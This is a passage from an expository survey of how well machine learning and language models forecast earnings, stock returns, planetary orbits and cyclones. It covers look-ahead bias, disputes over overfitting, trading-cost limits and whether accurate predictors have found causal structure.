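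Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested directly for this kind of leak. They chose events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied, so a model that predicts them must be using later knowledge. For instance, if a model reads a discussion between managers and investors from early autumn 2019 and lists a coronavirus pandemic among the company's risks, it must have learned of the pandemic from later text. They found evidence of look-ahead bias in models' predictions of companies' risks from such discussions and of election winners from candidates' biographies.

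More recent papers question language models' apparent success in finance. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that these models often beat traditional statistics and standard machine learning in published tests, but that an off-the-shelf model may have been trained on data that includes the outcomes. A high score may therefore reflect recall rather than reasoning. *Caution Ahead*, which examines look-ahead bias and how AI models handle numbers, attributes much of the models' superior performance on accounting and finance tasks to modelling artefacts.

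Mirova's *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* describes a study in which Li, Shen, Tu and Zhou gave GPT 7,114 earnings announcements from 1,000 companies and asked it to pick out the important sentences, extract the figures and forecast the next year's earnings per share. GPT chose sentences consistently, and its choices resembled a human reader's. This makes it a more plausible substitute for an analyst, but choosing the right sentences doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

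People would face the same difficulty in a test on past data. Nobody who remembers the financial crisis can now forecast bank earnings for 2008 from the 2007 accounts alone, however long they study them. Forecasting earnings that companies have not yet announced avoids the problem for both people and models, but each company provides only four quarterly results a year to test the forecasts against.

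## Stock returns: what specialised models find and how much survives

Share returns are harder to predict than earnings because the price already includes what people expect. If everyone expects a company's earnings to double, an analyst who forecasts the same may score very well. But buyers will have bid up the share before the results come out, so its return depends mostly on how far the results differ from their expectations. To predict the return, a forecaster needs to know something that the price doesn't reflect.

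The efficient market hypothesis, associated mainly with the economist Eugene Fama, holds that prices reflect all available information. A weaker version allows for small profits, because nobody would pay to gather information if it earned them nothing. Both versions imply a low noise ceiling, and published results fit this. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that the R-squared of return predictions rarely exceeds 5%.

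The history is also short, and data on thousands of shares each month helps less than it might because shares tend to rise and fall together. Unlike Goldberg's psychiatric patients, who did not change when he found a formula that predicted their diagnoses, share returns can change when someone finds a pattern in them. Traders who learn that a certain kind of share does well will buy it, which raises its price now and lowers its return later.

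The stock market is one of the closest substitutes for a human with unlimited time. A model that reliably makes money when its forecasts differ from those implied by share prices has therefore outperformed a much stronger forecaster than a single analyst. However, programs now do much of the trading, so the price is no longer a purely human forecast.

### Thirty years of forecasts for American shares

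*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared methods for predicting the next month's return on individual American shares. The data covered nearly 30,000 shares from 1957 to 2016. For each share and month, the models received 94 characteristics, such as the company's size, recent returns and ratio of book value to price, along with eight measures of the wider economy. Combining these and adding the company's industry produced more than 900 inputs. The researchers trained the models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose settings such as the depth of the decision trees, and tested them on 1987 to 2016, retraining once a year.

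| Method | Monthly out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all the inputs | −3.46% |
| Ordinary regression on three characteristics | 0.16% |
| Random forest | 0.33% |
| Boosted trees (each small tree corrects the errors of the ones before it) | 0.34% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |

The baseline for these figures is a forecast that every share will earn the same as cash. The ordinary regression on all the inputs did much worse than this baseline because it fitted hundreds of weights to noise. The best models explained less than 0.5% of the variation in returns.

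Even that small predictive power produced strong results in simulated trading. Each month the researchers simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecast returns and short-selling the tenth with the lowest, betting that their prices would fall. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. The neural network's portfolio, when weighted towards larger companies, had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than double that of a leading regression-based strategy.

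The most important inputs were largely the same across methods. Recent price trends mattered most, followed by measures of how easily a share trades and how volatile it is. Gu and colleagues attribute the success of trees and neural networks to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, shares tend to do slightly worse after a good month and slightly better after a bad one, but this reversal depends on company size in a way that a weighted sum of size and the past month's return cannot represent. In small companies the reversal followed both good and bad months, while in large ones it mainly followed good months.

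However, people had already found nearly all the variables the models used. The 94 characteristics came from decades of research by economists, who typically sorted shares into groups by some characteristic and compared the groups' later returns. The models' contribution was to combine them, which raised the R-squared from 0.16% to 0.40%. This resembles Dawes's conclusion that experts choose variables well but combine them badly. A patient person with the data could find the interaction between size and reversal by sorting the shares twice. Finding and weighing hundreds of such interactions would be much closer to running the model by hand. A network of this size has about 30,000 parameters, so one forecast would take a person about a week at ten seconds per operation.

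The choice of inputs also relied partly on hindsight. Researchers published many of the 94 characteristics after the test period began in 1987, and did so because those characteristics had predicted returns in data that overlapped with the test. An investor in 1987 would not have known which ones to collect. Kelly also works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm with a commercial interest in such research.

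A high predicted return doesn't necessarily mean that investors have made a mistake. Gu and colleagues say they are measuring risk premiums, the extra returns that investors demand for holding risky shares. If investors pay less for a share because it might collapse in a recession, a model can predict its higher average return without any information that investors lack.

### What a small R-squared is worth

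Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, worked out how much an investor gains from a weak signal. Suppose that next month's return on the stock market, above the return on cash, is

*r* = μ + *x* + *e*

where μ is the long-run average, *x* is the part that the signal predicts and *e* is noise. *x* and *e* both average zero. The investor wants a high average return but dislikes variance, to a degree given by the risk aversion γ.

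An investor who cannot see *x* should put a fraction μ / (γ · Var[*r*]) of their wealth into shares. This earns an average of *S*²/γ above cash, where *S* is the market's Sharpe ratio. An investor who can see *x* should put in (μ + *x*) / (γ · Var[*e*]), which is more in promising months and less in poor ones. The average return above cash then becomes

(1/γ) · (*S*² + *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of the variance that the signal predicts. Since 1871, the squared monthly Sharpe ratio of American shares has been about 0.012. With an R-squared of 0.004, as in the best row of the table, the new value is

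(0.012 + 0.004) / (1 − 0.004) = 0.016

which is about a third higher than 0.012. The signal is tiny compared with the noise, but it is not tiny compared with the reward that investors normally get for taking risk.

Suppose the market earns 0.6% a month above cash on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5%, and γ is 3. Without the signal, the investor keeps about 66% of their money in shares. The signal typically moves the expected return up or down by about 0.35 percentage points. When the expected return is 0.95%, the investor borrows a little to hold 105% in shares, and when it is 0.25%, they hold 28%.

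An R-squared of 0.004 corresponds to a correlation of 0.063 between forecast and return. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the forecast gets the direction right 52% of the time. A correlation that small would take about 1,000 months, or 83 years, of a single series to stand out from chance by two standard errors, so a trader with a lifetime's experience of one market would have no reliable way to notice it. But someone who makes a 52% bet on each of 1,000 unrelated shares has about a 90% chance of being right more often than wrong. Real shares are related, so the true odds are worse, but a model can profit from patterns this weak by spreading its bets.

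The calculation overstates the signal's value in some ways. Part of the extra return comes from taking more risk, the formula leaves out trading costs, and it assumes that the investor knows the true relationship rather than an estimate of it. By the same calculation, an R-squared of 5% would multiply the average return by more than five, and Campbell and Thompson argue that regressions with a large R-squared "would be too profitable to believe".

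Campbell and Thompson also found that a little theory can improve forecasts. Ordinary regressions often predicted the market worse than its historical average did. In the early 1930s, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, which in theory should mean high returns ahead. But the regression, fitted to the short history available, had estimated the opposite relationship, so it predicted that shares would do worse than cash. Campbell and Thompson ignored any relationship whose sign contradicted theory and replaced negative forecasts with zero. This almost always improved the forecasts and never made them worse.

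They then stopped fitting weights altogether. In a simple model of steady growth, the expected return is the dividend yield plus the growth rate, and the growth rate is the fraction of profits the company keeps multiplied by its return on equity. If shares yield 4%, companies keep half their profits, and they earn 6% on equity, the forecast is 4% + 3%, or 7%. Across several versions of this approach, the monthly R-squared was between 0.24% and 0.97%, compared with −0.66% to 0.32% for the unrestricted regressions. These figures are for the whole market, so they can't be compared with those for individual shares.

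This is a good example of what Felin and Holweg hoped theory could do, because someone could work out the rule by thinking about what a share is worth, then apply it by hand. Even a slightly wrong theory can help by lowering the variance of the forecasts more than it raises their bias. However, Campbell and Thompson chose their restrictions with hindsight over the whole twentieth century, and the advantage over the historical average was smaller after 1980.

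### Twelve thousand weights from twelve months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued nearly the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They claimed that larger models predict the market better, even when they have far more weights than months of data to fit them.

They started with 15 standard predictors of the American market, such as dividend yields and interest rates. They made each new input by taking a randomly weighted sum of the predictors and applying a sine or cosine to it. They made up to 12,000 of these inputs, known as random features, and fitted a weight to each one using only the previous 12 months of returns. With so many weights, countless combinations fit the 12 months perfectly, so they used ridge regression, which chooses among them by penalising large weights. The profits from moving money in and out of the market on the model's forecasts grew with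 the number of features. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same procedure, uses 600 features because the measured benefits disappear beyond 50 features per month of data.

Nagel (2025) objected that the model had not learned much from the predictors. However many features it has, its forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each of those months resemble today's. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones, and the model predicts that recent returns will continue. Traders have long bet on this pattern, known as momentum. Kelly and Malamud defended the original result in a reply later that year.

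Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, accept part of the original finding. Out-of-sample error rose sharply as the number of features approached the number of months, then fell as they added more. But with any number of features, the model without a penalty did worse than a forecast that repeated the average past return. A very strong penalty lowered the error because it shrank all 12,000 weights almost to nothing, which left a forecast close to that average.

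The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of a model's complexity. Guo and colleagues prefer the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. A model with 1,000 features and a huge penalty has about 1 effective degree of freedom, while one with 15 features and no penalty has 16.

Guo and colleagues also give a simple reason for the reported profits. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou left out the intercept, the constant that normally lets a regression predict the average return. Their features did not average zero, so the features could stand in for the missing constant, and the forecasts came to follow the historical average. When Guo and colleagues centred the features on zero, the models could no longer time the market. Models trained on the real predictors also did not do statistically significantly better than models trained on randomly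 shuffled ones, which could not have contained any information. The forecasts had looked successful before 1975 but failed afterwards.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the large model found hidden patterns in these 15 predictors, though it doesn't quite settle the dispute. Guo and colleagues prove their theoretical results for independent errors, and they acknowledge that real returns and predictors are more complicated. The two sides also emphasise different scores. A forecast that gets the direction right but exaggerates the size can have a larger squared error than a forecast of the average return and still make money. It is harder to dismiss the shuffling test on those grounds.

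If the critics are right, a patient person could do as well as this model by averaging past returns. But the dispute covers only one series with very little data. Gu and colleagues had data on thousands of shares each month, and their large models beat small ones by a clear margin.

### What happens once people know

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tests 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. It compares the profits from trading on each one during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication. Compared with the original sample period, profits were on average 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it.

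The first fall is an upper estimate of how much of the original result came from luck or selective searching. Publication does not change the companies, so the further fall suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. The patterns did not disappear completely, which suggests that many were real and that something, such as risk or the cost of trading, stopped investors from eliminating them.

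Trading costs alone can wipe out the profit from a weak signal. Suppose a fund holds $1 of favoured shares, short-sells $1 of unpopular ones, and replaces everything each month. It must sell the old holdings, buy new ones, close the old short positions and open new ones, which adds up to $4 of trades. If trading costs 0.25% of the amount traded, the fund loses 1 cent a month for each dollar of favoured shares, or about 12% a year.

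*Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2023) found that neural networks earned much of their simulated profit during turbulent periods and from shares that are difficult to trade, such as those of tiny or financially distressed companies. Excluding those shares reduced the profits considerably, and reasonable trading costs reduced them further because the models' forecasts changed so often. Some of the patterns may have survived because they were hard or expensive to exploit, so a person could have known about them for years and correctly decided that they were not worth trading.

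Newer models face the same limits. In a study described by the University of Chicago's Booth business school, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 2 billion daily returns from 94 countries. General-purpose forecasting models did badly on shares, but models trained only on financial data did much better. The best transformer in the main comparison returned about 37% a year, while boosted trees, which take much less computing power to train, returned about 47%. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to more than $2 million in 20 years. Campbell and Thompson's warning applies here, since an investor who could really earn that would soon own a good part of the market.

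### Competitions and funds

The M6 competition, organised by the Greek forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, ruled out hindsight by collecting forecasts live for a year from early 2022. Every four weeks, teams predicted how 100 assets would rank by return. Half were large American shares and half were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets. For each asset, teams gave the probability that it would finish in each fifth of the ranking. They also chose a portfolio. Teams could use any data or method.

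Only about a quarter of the 163 teams forecast better than a baseline that gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth. Not many more beat a simple portfolio, and the teams with the best forecasts were generally not those with the best investments. A year is a short test, and the organisers did not compare people with models under controlled conditions. Still, if off-the-shelf machine learning made returns easy to predict, more teams should have beaten a baseline that contains no information.

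Funds that publicly rely on AI have done little better. In *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?*, Chen and Ren (2022) found that these funds did not beat the market but did beat comparable funds with human managers. They attribute part of the advantage to lower turnover and fewer typical human errors, such as selling winning shares too early. That part would come more from consistency, as with Goldberg's models of clinicians, than from discovering new patterns. There were very few of these funds, and most had short records.

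The great exception is Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that it returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and 39% after fees. Luck can't plausibly explain this record. Mathematicians and computer scientists built the fund's systems, which make many short-term trades based on statistical patterns, some of which reportedly had no obvious explanation.

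Renaissance keeps Medallion's methods secret and restricts the fund almost entirely to employees, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the return comes from prediction and how much from borrowing, low trading costs or speed. The firm also limits the fund's size, presumably because larger trades would move prices and wipe out the profits. Renaissance's funds for outside investors, which are larger and hold shares for longer, lost heavily in 2020, when Medallion reportedly gained 76%. Medallion's record suggests that models can find patterns most people have missed. But Renaissance's staff had data, computers and decades to work on the models, so the record also shows what people can achieve with a lot of time.

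Speed matters even more at trading firms such as Hudson River Trading, which handles roughly 10% of American share trading. Chicago Booth reports that the firm trains large models on more than 100 terabytes of market data and earned an estimated $12.3 billion in net trading revenue in 2025. Much of such a firm's business is constantly quoting prices at which it will buy and sell, so its revenue is weak evidence of how well it predicts next month's returns.

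Linna and colleagues (2025) trained a model called LOBERT on 470 million messages about orders for four American shares. It correctly predicted which of 293 types the next message would be nearly 28% of the time, compared with about 6% for earlier models. Many of these messages come from other programs reacting within milliseconds, so in a live market the opportunity would be gone before a human trader had read the first message. Speed would not matter in a test on old records, where a person with unlimited time might well work out some of the programs' habits.

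### People, language models and narrow models

In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), deHaan, Lee and colleagues compared a narrow model with professional investors. Their "AI analyst" used only public information to adjust the portfolios of American mutual funds each quarter between 1990 and 2020. The funds' managers had beaten their benchmarks by about $2.8 million a quarter on average. The model's changes would have added about $17 million a quarter, and it did better than 93% of the managers over the period.

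The managers had access to all the model's information and could also talk to companies, so the model's advantage did not come from having more information. They had three months between adjustments, but they also had to deal with clients and follow many companies. They lacked the model's method of combining the data, and in 1990 nobody had the computers to run it cheaply. The comparison is also a simulation, in which the model's trades did not compete with those of other investors using the same model. If most funds had used it, prices would have adjusted and much of the gain would have disappeared. The study is good evidence that managers left useful public information unused, but weaker evidence that they could not have used it with more time.

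*When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025) compares language models with narrow models at ranking between 5 and 36 shares in large Indian companies by their next-day return. The narrow models, a ridge regression and a random forest, were trained on four years of past returns before each month of testing. The language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, were given the same kind of price and volume figures, along with written rules of thumb, such as that a sharp fall often partly reverses the next day, but were not fitted to past returns. GPT-5 could reason for only 512 tokens before answering.

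| Model | Sharpe ratio after trading costs |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.47 |
| Random forest | 0.48 |
| GPT-5, blended to steady its forecasts | −0.43 |
| GPT-5 | −5.67 |

No model ranked the shares significantly better than ridge regression, and GPT-5's rankings got worse as the number of shares increased. Its budget of 512 tokens allowed about 100 tokens per share for 5 shares but only 14 for 36, which left little room for reasoning. Its situation was closest to that of a person with a page of figures, some general advice and a few minutes to think. The regression is a weighted sum that a person could calculate by hand, but its weights were learned from the outcomes.

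The trading results need caution because a simple regression on public prices achieved a Sharpe ratio above 4, which is hard to believe and probably reflects overly favourable assumptions in the simulation. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the language models had larger or smaller squared errors than the regression. The ranking results are more reliable, although they come from one author and one market.

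Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game that tested chatbots against expert traders. For each of 15 days between 2008 and 2022, players saw the next day's front page of the Wall Street Journal, with any mention of market movements blacked out, and bet on whether American shares and government bonds would rise or fall that day. Because players had the news in advance, the game tested whether they could work out how prices would react to it. The experts included the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a major American bank. Elm Wealth, an investment firm, mentions no time limit.

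| Player | Bets in the right direction | Average final wealth, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five expert traders | About the same as Claude and ChatGPT | $2.3 million |
| Claude, standard version | 60.7% | $2.6 million |
| ChatGPT, standard version | 54.3% | $1.5 million |
| Grok, standard version | 48.8% | $1.0 million |
| Gemini, standard version | 42.3% | $0.5 million |
| Claude, high reasoning | 67.9% | $3.3 million |
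| ChatGPT, high reasoning | 62.6% | $2.8 million |
| Gemini, high reasoning | 55.3% | $0.5 million |

The two ChatGPT rows are the closest thing here to a test of extra thinking time, because both used GPT-5 and only the reasoning effort changed. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with more reasoning. But there were only 30 different bets, two for each day, so the gain is two or three more correct answers and could easily be chance. The models' training data may also have included how markets moved on these dates. Elm Wealth told the models not to use market data and checked whether most of them complied by reading their reasoning, but a crash in the training data could still influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

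Players chose how much to borrow and bet, as well as which direction to bet. The high-reasoning version of Gemini was right about the direction more often than not but still lost about half its money. Its average daily return was 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. An investment's growth rate is roughly its average return minus half the variance, which here is 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day. Most of the experts bet sensible amounts. Elm Wealth had earlier given 120 people with financial training $50 each to bet with. On average they only broke even, and about one in six lost everything.

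When Elm Wealth asked the chatbots about coin flips, they could explain the standard formula for sizing bets, but they failed to apply it to shares and bonds. After reading the firm's book on the subject, they bet much less and all four made money on average, although they were no better at predicting the direction of prices.

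## Whether accurate predictors have found causes

A fund can profit from a pattern in share returns without knowing what causes it. A bolder claim for specialised models would be that they detect causal structure that a patient human would miss. Causal structure means the facts about what would change if somebody intervened, as opposed to what tends to occur together. High accuracy alone cannot establish this claim, because a forecast may be accurate for reasons that have little to do with causes.

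### Watching a price fall and making it fall

Statisticians write P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of *Y* when *X* happens to occur, and P(*Y* | do(*X*)) for the probability of *Y* when somebody makes *X* occur.

Imagine two shares, A and B, that many funds have bought with borrowed money. On some days lenders quietly cut back, and the funds have to sell both shares, A in the morning and B in the afternoon. Nobody else can see the shortage of funding. Over 1,000 days, the figures might be:

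| | Days | A falls | B falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding shortage | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| No shortage | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| All days | 1,000 | 260 | 260 | 170 |

B falls on 170 of the 260 days when A has fallen (65%), but on only 90 of the other 740 (12%). A narrow model trained on the two prices would therefore learn to forecast B well from A. Now suppose a trader forces A down every morning by selling huge numbers of shares. The lenders behave as before, so B still falls on 260 days in 1,000. In symbols, P(B falls | A falls) is 0.65, while P(B falls | do(A falls)) is 0.26.

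Someone who makes small bets on B needs only the 65% figure. A regulator who wants to protect B by propping up A needs to know that B will fall on 26% of days whatever happens to A. Event forecasters may have to answer both kinds of question, such as whether a war will start and whether sanctions would prevent it. A network may predict pneumonia from traces that a particular hospital's scanner leaves in its images, but scanning a patient there would not cause the disease.

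### Opposite causes, identical data

Suppose the daily movements of A and B each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. At least three causal stories fit:

| Story | How the movements arise | Average effect on B of pushing A up by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A moves B | B = 0.6 × A + noise with variance 0.64 | +1.2 |
| B moves A | A = 0.6 × B + noise with variance 0.64 | 0 |
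| Hidden funding *F* moves both | A and B each equal √0.6 × *F* + their own noise with variance 0.4 | 0 |

If *F* and all the noise follow bell curves, the three stories produce exactly the same pattern of data, so no amount of records, thinking time or computing power would distinguish them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations alone are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

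Choosing between the stories takes an experiment or an extra assumption. Sometimes the experiment happens by accident, as when New York's courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Assumptions can come from general knowledge. If A always moves in the morning and B in the afternoon, B's movement cannot have caused A's, though a hidden cause could still have moved both. A person who once worked for a lender might also suspect the funding. Such knowledge gives people an advantage over a model trained only on prices, but the advantage comes from having more information.

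### When the noise reveals the direction

The bell curves matter in that example. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) showed that a program can recover the direction of cause from observations alone if effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve (is "non-Gaussian"). The method is called LiNGAM, short for Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model.

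Two coins are enough to show the idea. The first coin moves A by +1 or −1. B then moves by the same amount as A, plus another +1 or −1 from the second coin. Regressing B on A gives the forecast B = A, and regressing A on B gives A = B/2. The table shows the residuals, the errors in these forecasts.

| A | B | Residual when A predicts B | Residual when B predicts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
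| +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

When A predicts B, the residual is the second coin, which is independent of A. When B predicts A, the residual is 0 if B is at an extreme, but not if B is in the middle. B and this residual are still uncorrelated, so checking correlations alone would miss the difference between the two directions. As *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) explains, with non-Gaussian variables the residual is independent of the predictor only in the correct causal direction. With Gaussian variables, it is independent in both directions.

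For larger sets of variables, Shimizu and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA), a technique for separating mixed signals into independent sources. Here the sources are the separate bits of noise that enter each variable. ICA finds them, but in an arbitrary order and on an arbitrary scale. For the two coins, it might return 3 × A + 0 × B and −2 × A + 2 × B. The algorithm then takes four steps:

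1. It matches each source to a variable. The first source gives B no weight, so it must belong to A, and the other belongs to B.
2. It divides each source by the weight on its own variable, here 3 and 2, which gives A and B − A.
3. It reads off the effects. Since B − A is pure noise, B must equal A plus noise.
4. It looks for an order in which no later variable affects an earlier one. Here A comes before B.

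A later version, *DirectLiNGAM* (2011), removes one source at a time, so it finds the order in as many steps as there are variables.

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, tested their causal discovery method on simulated data that met its assumptions. With five variables and 10,000 samples, it found 97% of the real causal links and wrongly added 7% of the links that did not exist. With ten variables and 1,000 samples, it found 81% and wrongly added 22%.

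They also designed a test on 22 real series, including exchange rates and share prices. They cut each series into short runs, treated the values in a run as separate variables, and checked whether the method put them in the right time order. The test is neat because the right answer is known, but it suits share prices badly. A share price is roughly yesterday's price plus a random change, and the researchers note that the method cannot determine which way time runs in such a series. Even a perfect score would show only that the method can recover a known order, which is much easier than finding out whether one share's price affects another's.

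The funding shortage would also mislead LiNGAM, because the method assumes there are no hidden common causes. *Bayesian estimation of possible causal direction in the presence of latent confounders* (2013) calls this a "strong assumption" and proposes a version that allows hidden common causes but makes other assumptions. Sometimes the output shows a problem, for example when no causal order fits or the sources are not independent. But Shimizu and colleagues say that only experiments can verify a causal model, and they call LiNGAM's results "educated guesses".

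This is the best support for the claim that machines can detect causes people overlook. With dozens of variables and continuous noise, nobody would notice the asymmetry by looking at the data. A patient person could still find it by running the regressions in both directions and examining the residuals, and people invented the method by working out what patterns different causes would leave in the data. An ordinary narrow model, trained only to forecast B from A, does not compare the two directions.

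### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, asked what a system must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. Their theorem covers any agent with a goal, including a model whose goal is to forecast accurately. An agent's regret is how much worse its decisions are, on average, than the best possible ones.

Suppose someone tells the agent about a change, such as a trader forcing A down, and records the agent's decision. If the agent has zero regret under every such change, that person can use its decisions to reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects its score, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If the regret is small but not zero, they get an approximate causal model, which becomes more accurate as the regret shrinks.

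The proof relies on finding the points at which the best decision switches. In the market example, a trader has forced A down and the agent must bet on whether B will fall. The agent also knows that, with probability *q*, a second trader will force B down too. The chance that B falls is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.26

which reaches one half when *q* is about 0.32. If the agent starts betting on a fall at that point, the outsider can work backwards and find that P(B falls | do(A falls)) is 0.26. An agent that mistook the association for a cause would use 0.65 instead, and would bet on a fall even when *q* was zero.

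The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe, such as the funding shortage. The agent's decisions must also not affect its environment, which rules out a fund whose trades move prices. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to agents that do affect their environment. The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit several causal explanations equally well, no training method can reliably pick the right one. A model that has forecast thirty years of returns has shown that it works on one history, but the theorem requires it to cope with every possible intervention.

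The theorem also applies to people. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms in order to judge the patients' risks well from the start. A machine that did the job equally well would need the same knowledge, so the theorem gives no reason to think machines find more causes than people do.

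### Predicting orbits without gravity

Planets make a good test because people later found the cause of their motion. In the early seventeenth century, the German astronomer Johannes Kepler described their paths as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues examined whether a transformer would make the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its R-squared was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet stayed still.

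The researchers then trained the network a little further, to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned something like gravity, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The software produced five different formulas from five samples of the network's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass. It doesn't include distance, whereas Newton's force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

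Vafa and colleagues applied the same software to a much simpler predictor, which looked up the two most similar known cases using the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the software recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The comparison favoured the simple predictor, because the network was given only positions, and a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to find. In another version, with two bodies of similar mass, the network's formula was still wrong.

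They also tried three language models from 2025, whose training data presumably included Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions and 10 forces for each of five solar systems, though the prompt did not identify the forces as such. Most of the predictions were again poor.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training positions so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received and measured how accurately a weighted sum of its internal values reproduced the force and the shape of the ellipse.

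| Past positions visible | R-squared for the force | R-squared for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly. Given 100, it represented the ellipse instead, apparently by fitting a curve to those positions and continuing it. It also predicted better, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one further from the cause.

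The difference would matter if a passing star disturbed a planet. Newton's law could be used to calculate the new path immediately, while a curve-fitter would first need data from part of that path. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to handle unfamiliar situations better, though they present this as speculation. They also chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require only the current position and the previous one, so the crucial assumption came from people.

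These experiments are strong evidence that near-perfect prediction does not require knowing the underlying law. They are weaker evidence that people are better at finding laws, because Newton knew about falling objects and tides as well as planetary positions.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the records

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a similar check on real weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records. The researchers turned the strongest storms into grey swans for FourCastNet, an AI weather model, by deleting them from its training data.

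A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. Sun and colleagues took the global records for 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They trained one version of their model on what remained. As a control, they trained another after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting points, then tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

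The versions trained on strong storms forecast such storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. Each made 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, and almost all of these went below 970 hectopascals. The version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 and predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. When the researchers started it from a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It did about as well as the others on ordinary weather and storm paths, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed this weakness.

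The model could still transfer some of what it had learned from one region to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the North Atlantic or only the Western Pacific from the training data, the model correctly forecast that storms there would strengthen, and many of its pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on the full data. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressures, but they did not help in the same way because a different physical process drives them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines transfer between regions using Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

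The forecasts also broke a basic rule of physics. The wind and pressure around a cyclone have to balance, but in FourCastNet's forecasts they did not balance within about 200 km of the centre, even when the model had trained on the full records. A similar imbalance ruined Richardson's forecast, but FourCastNet could still forecast fairly well because it does not solve his equations.

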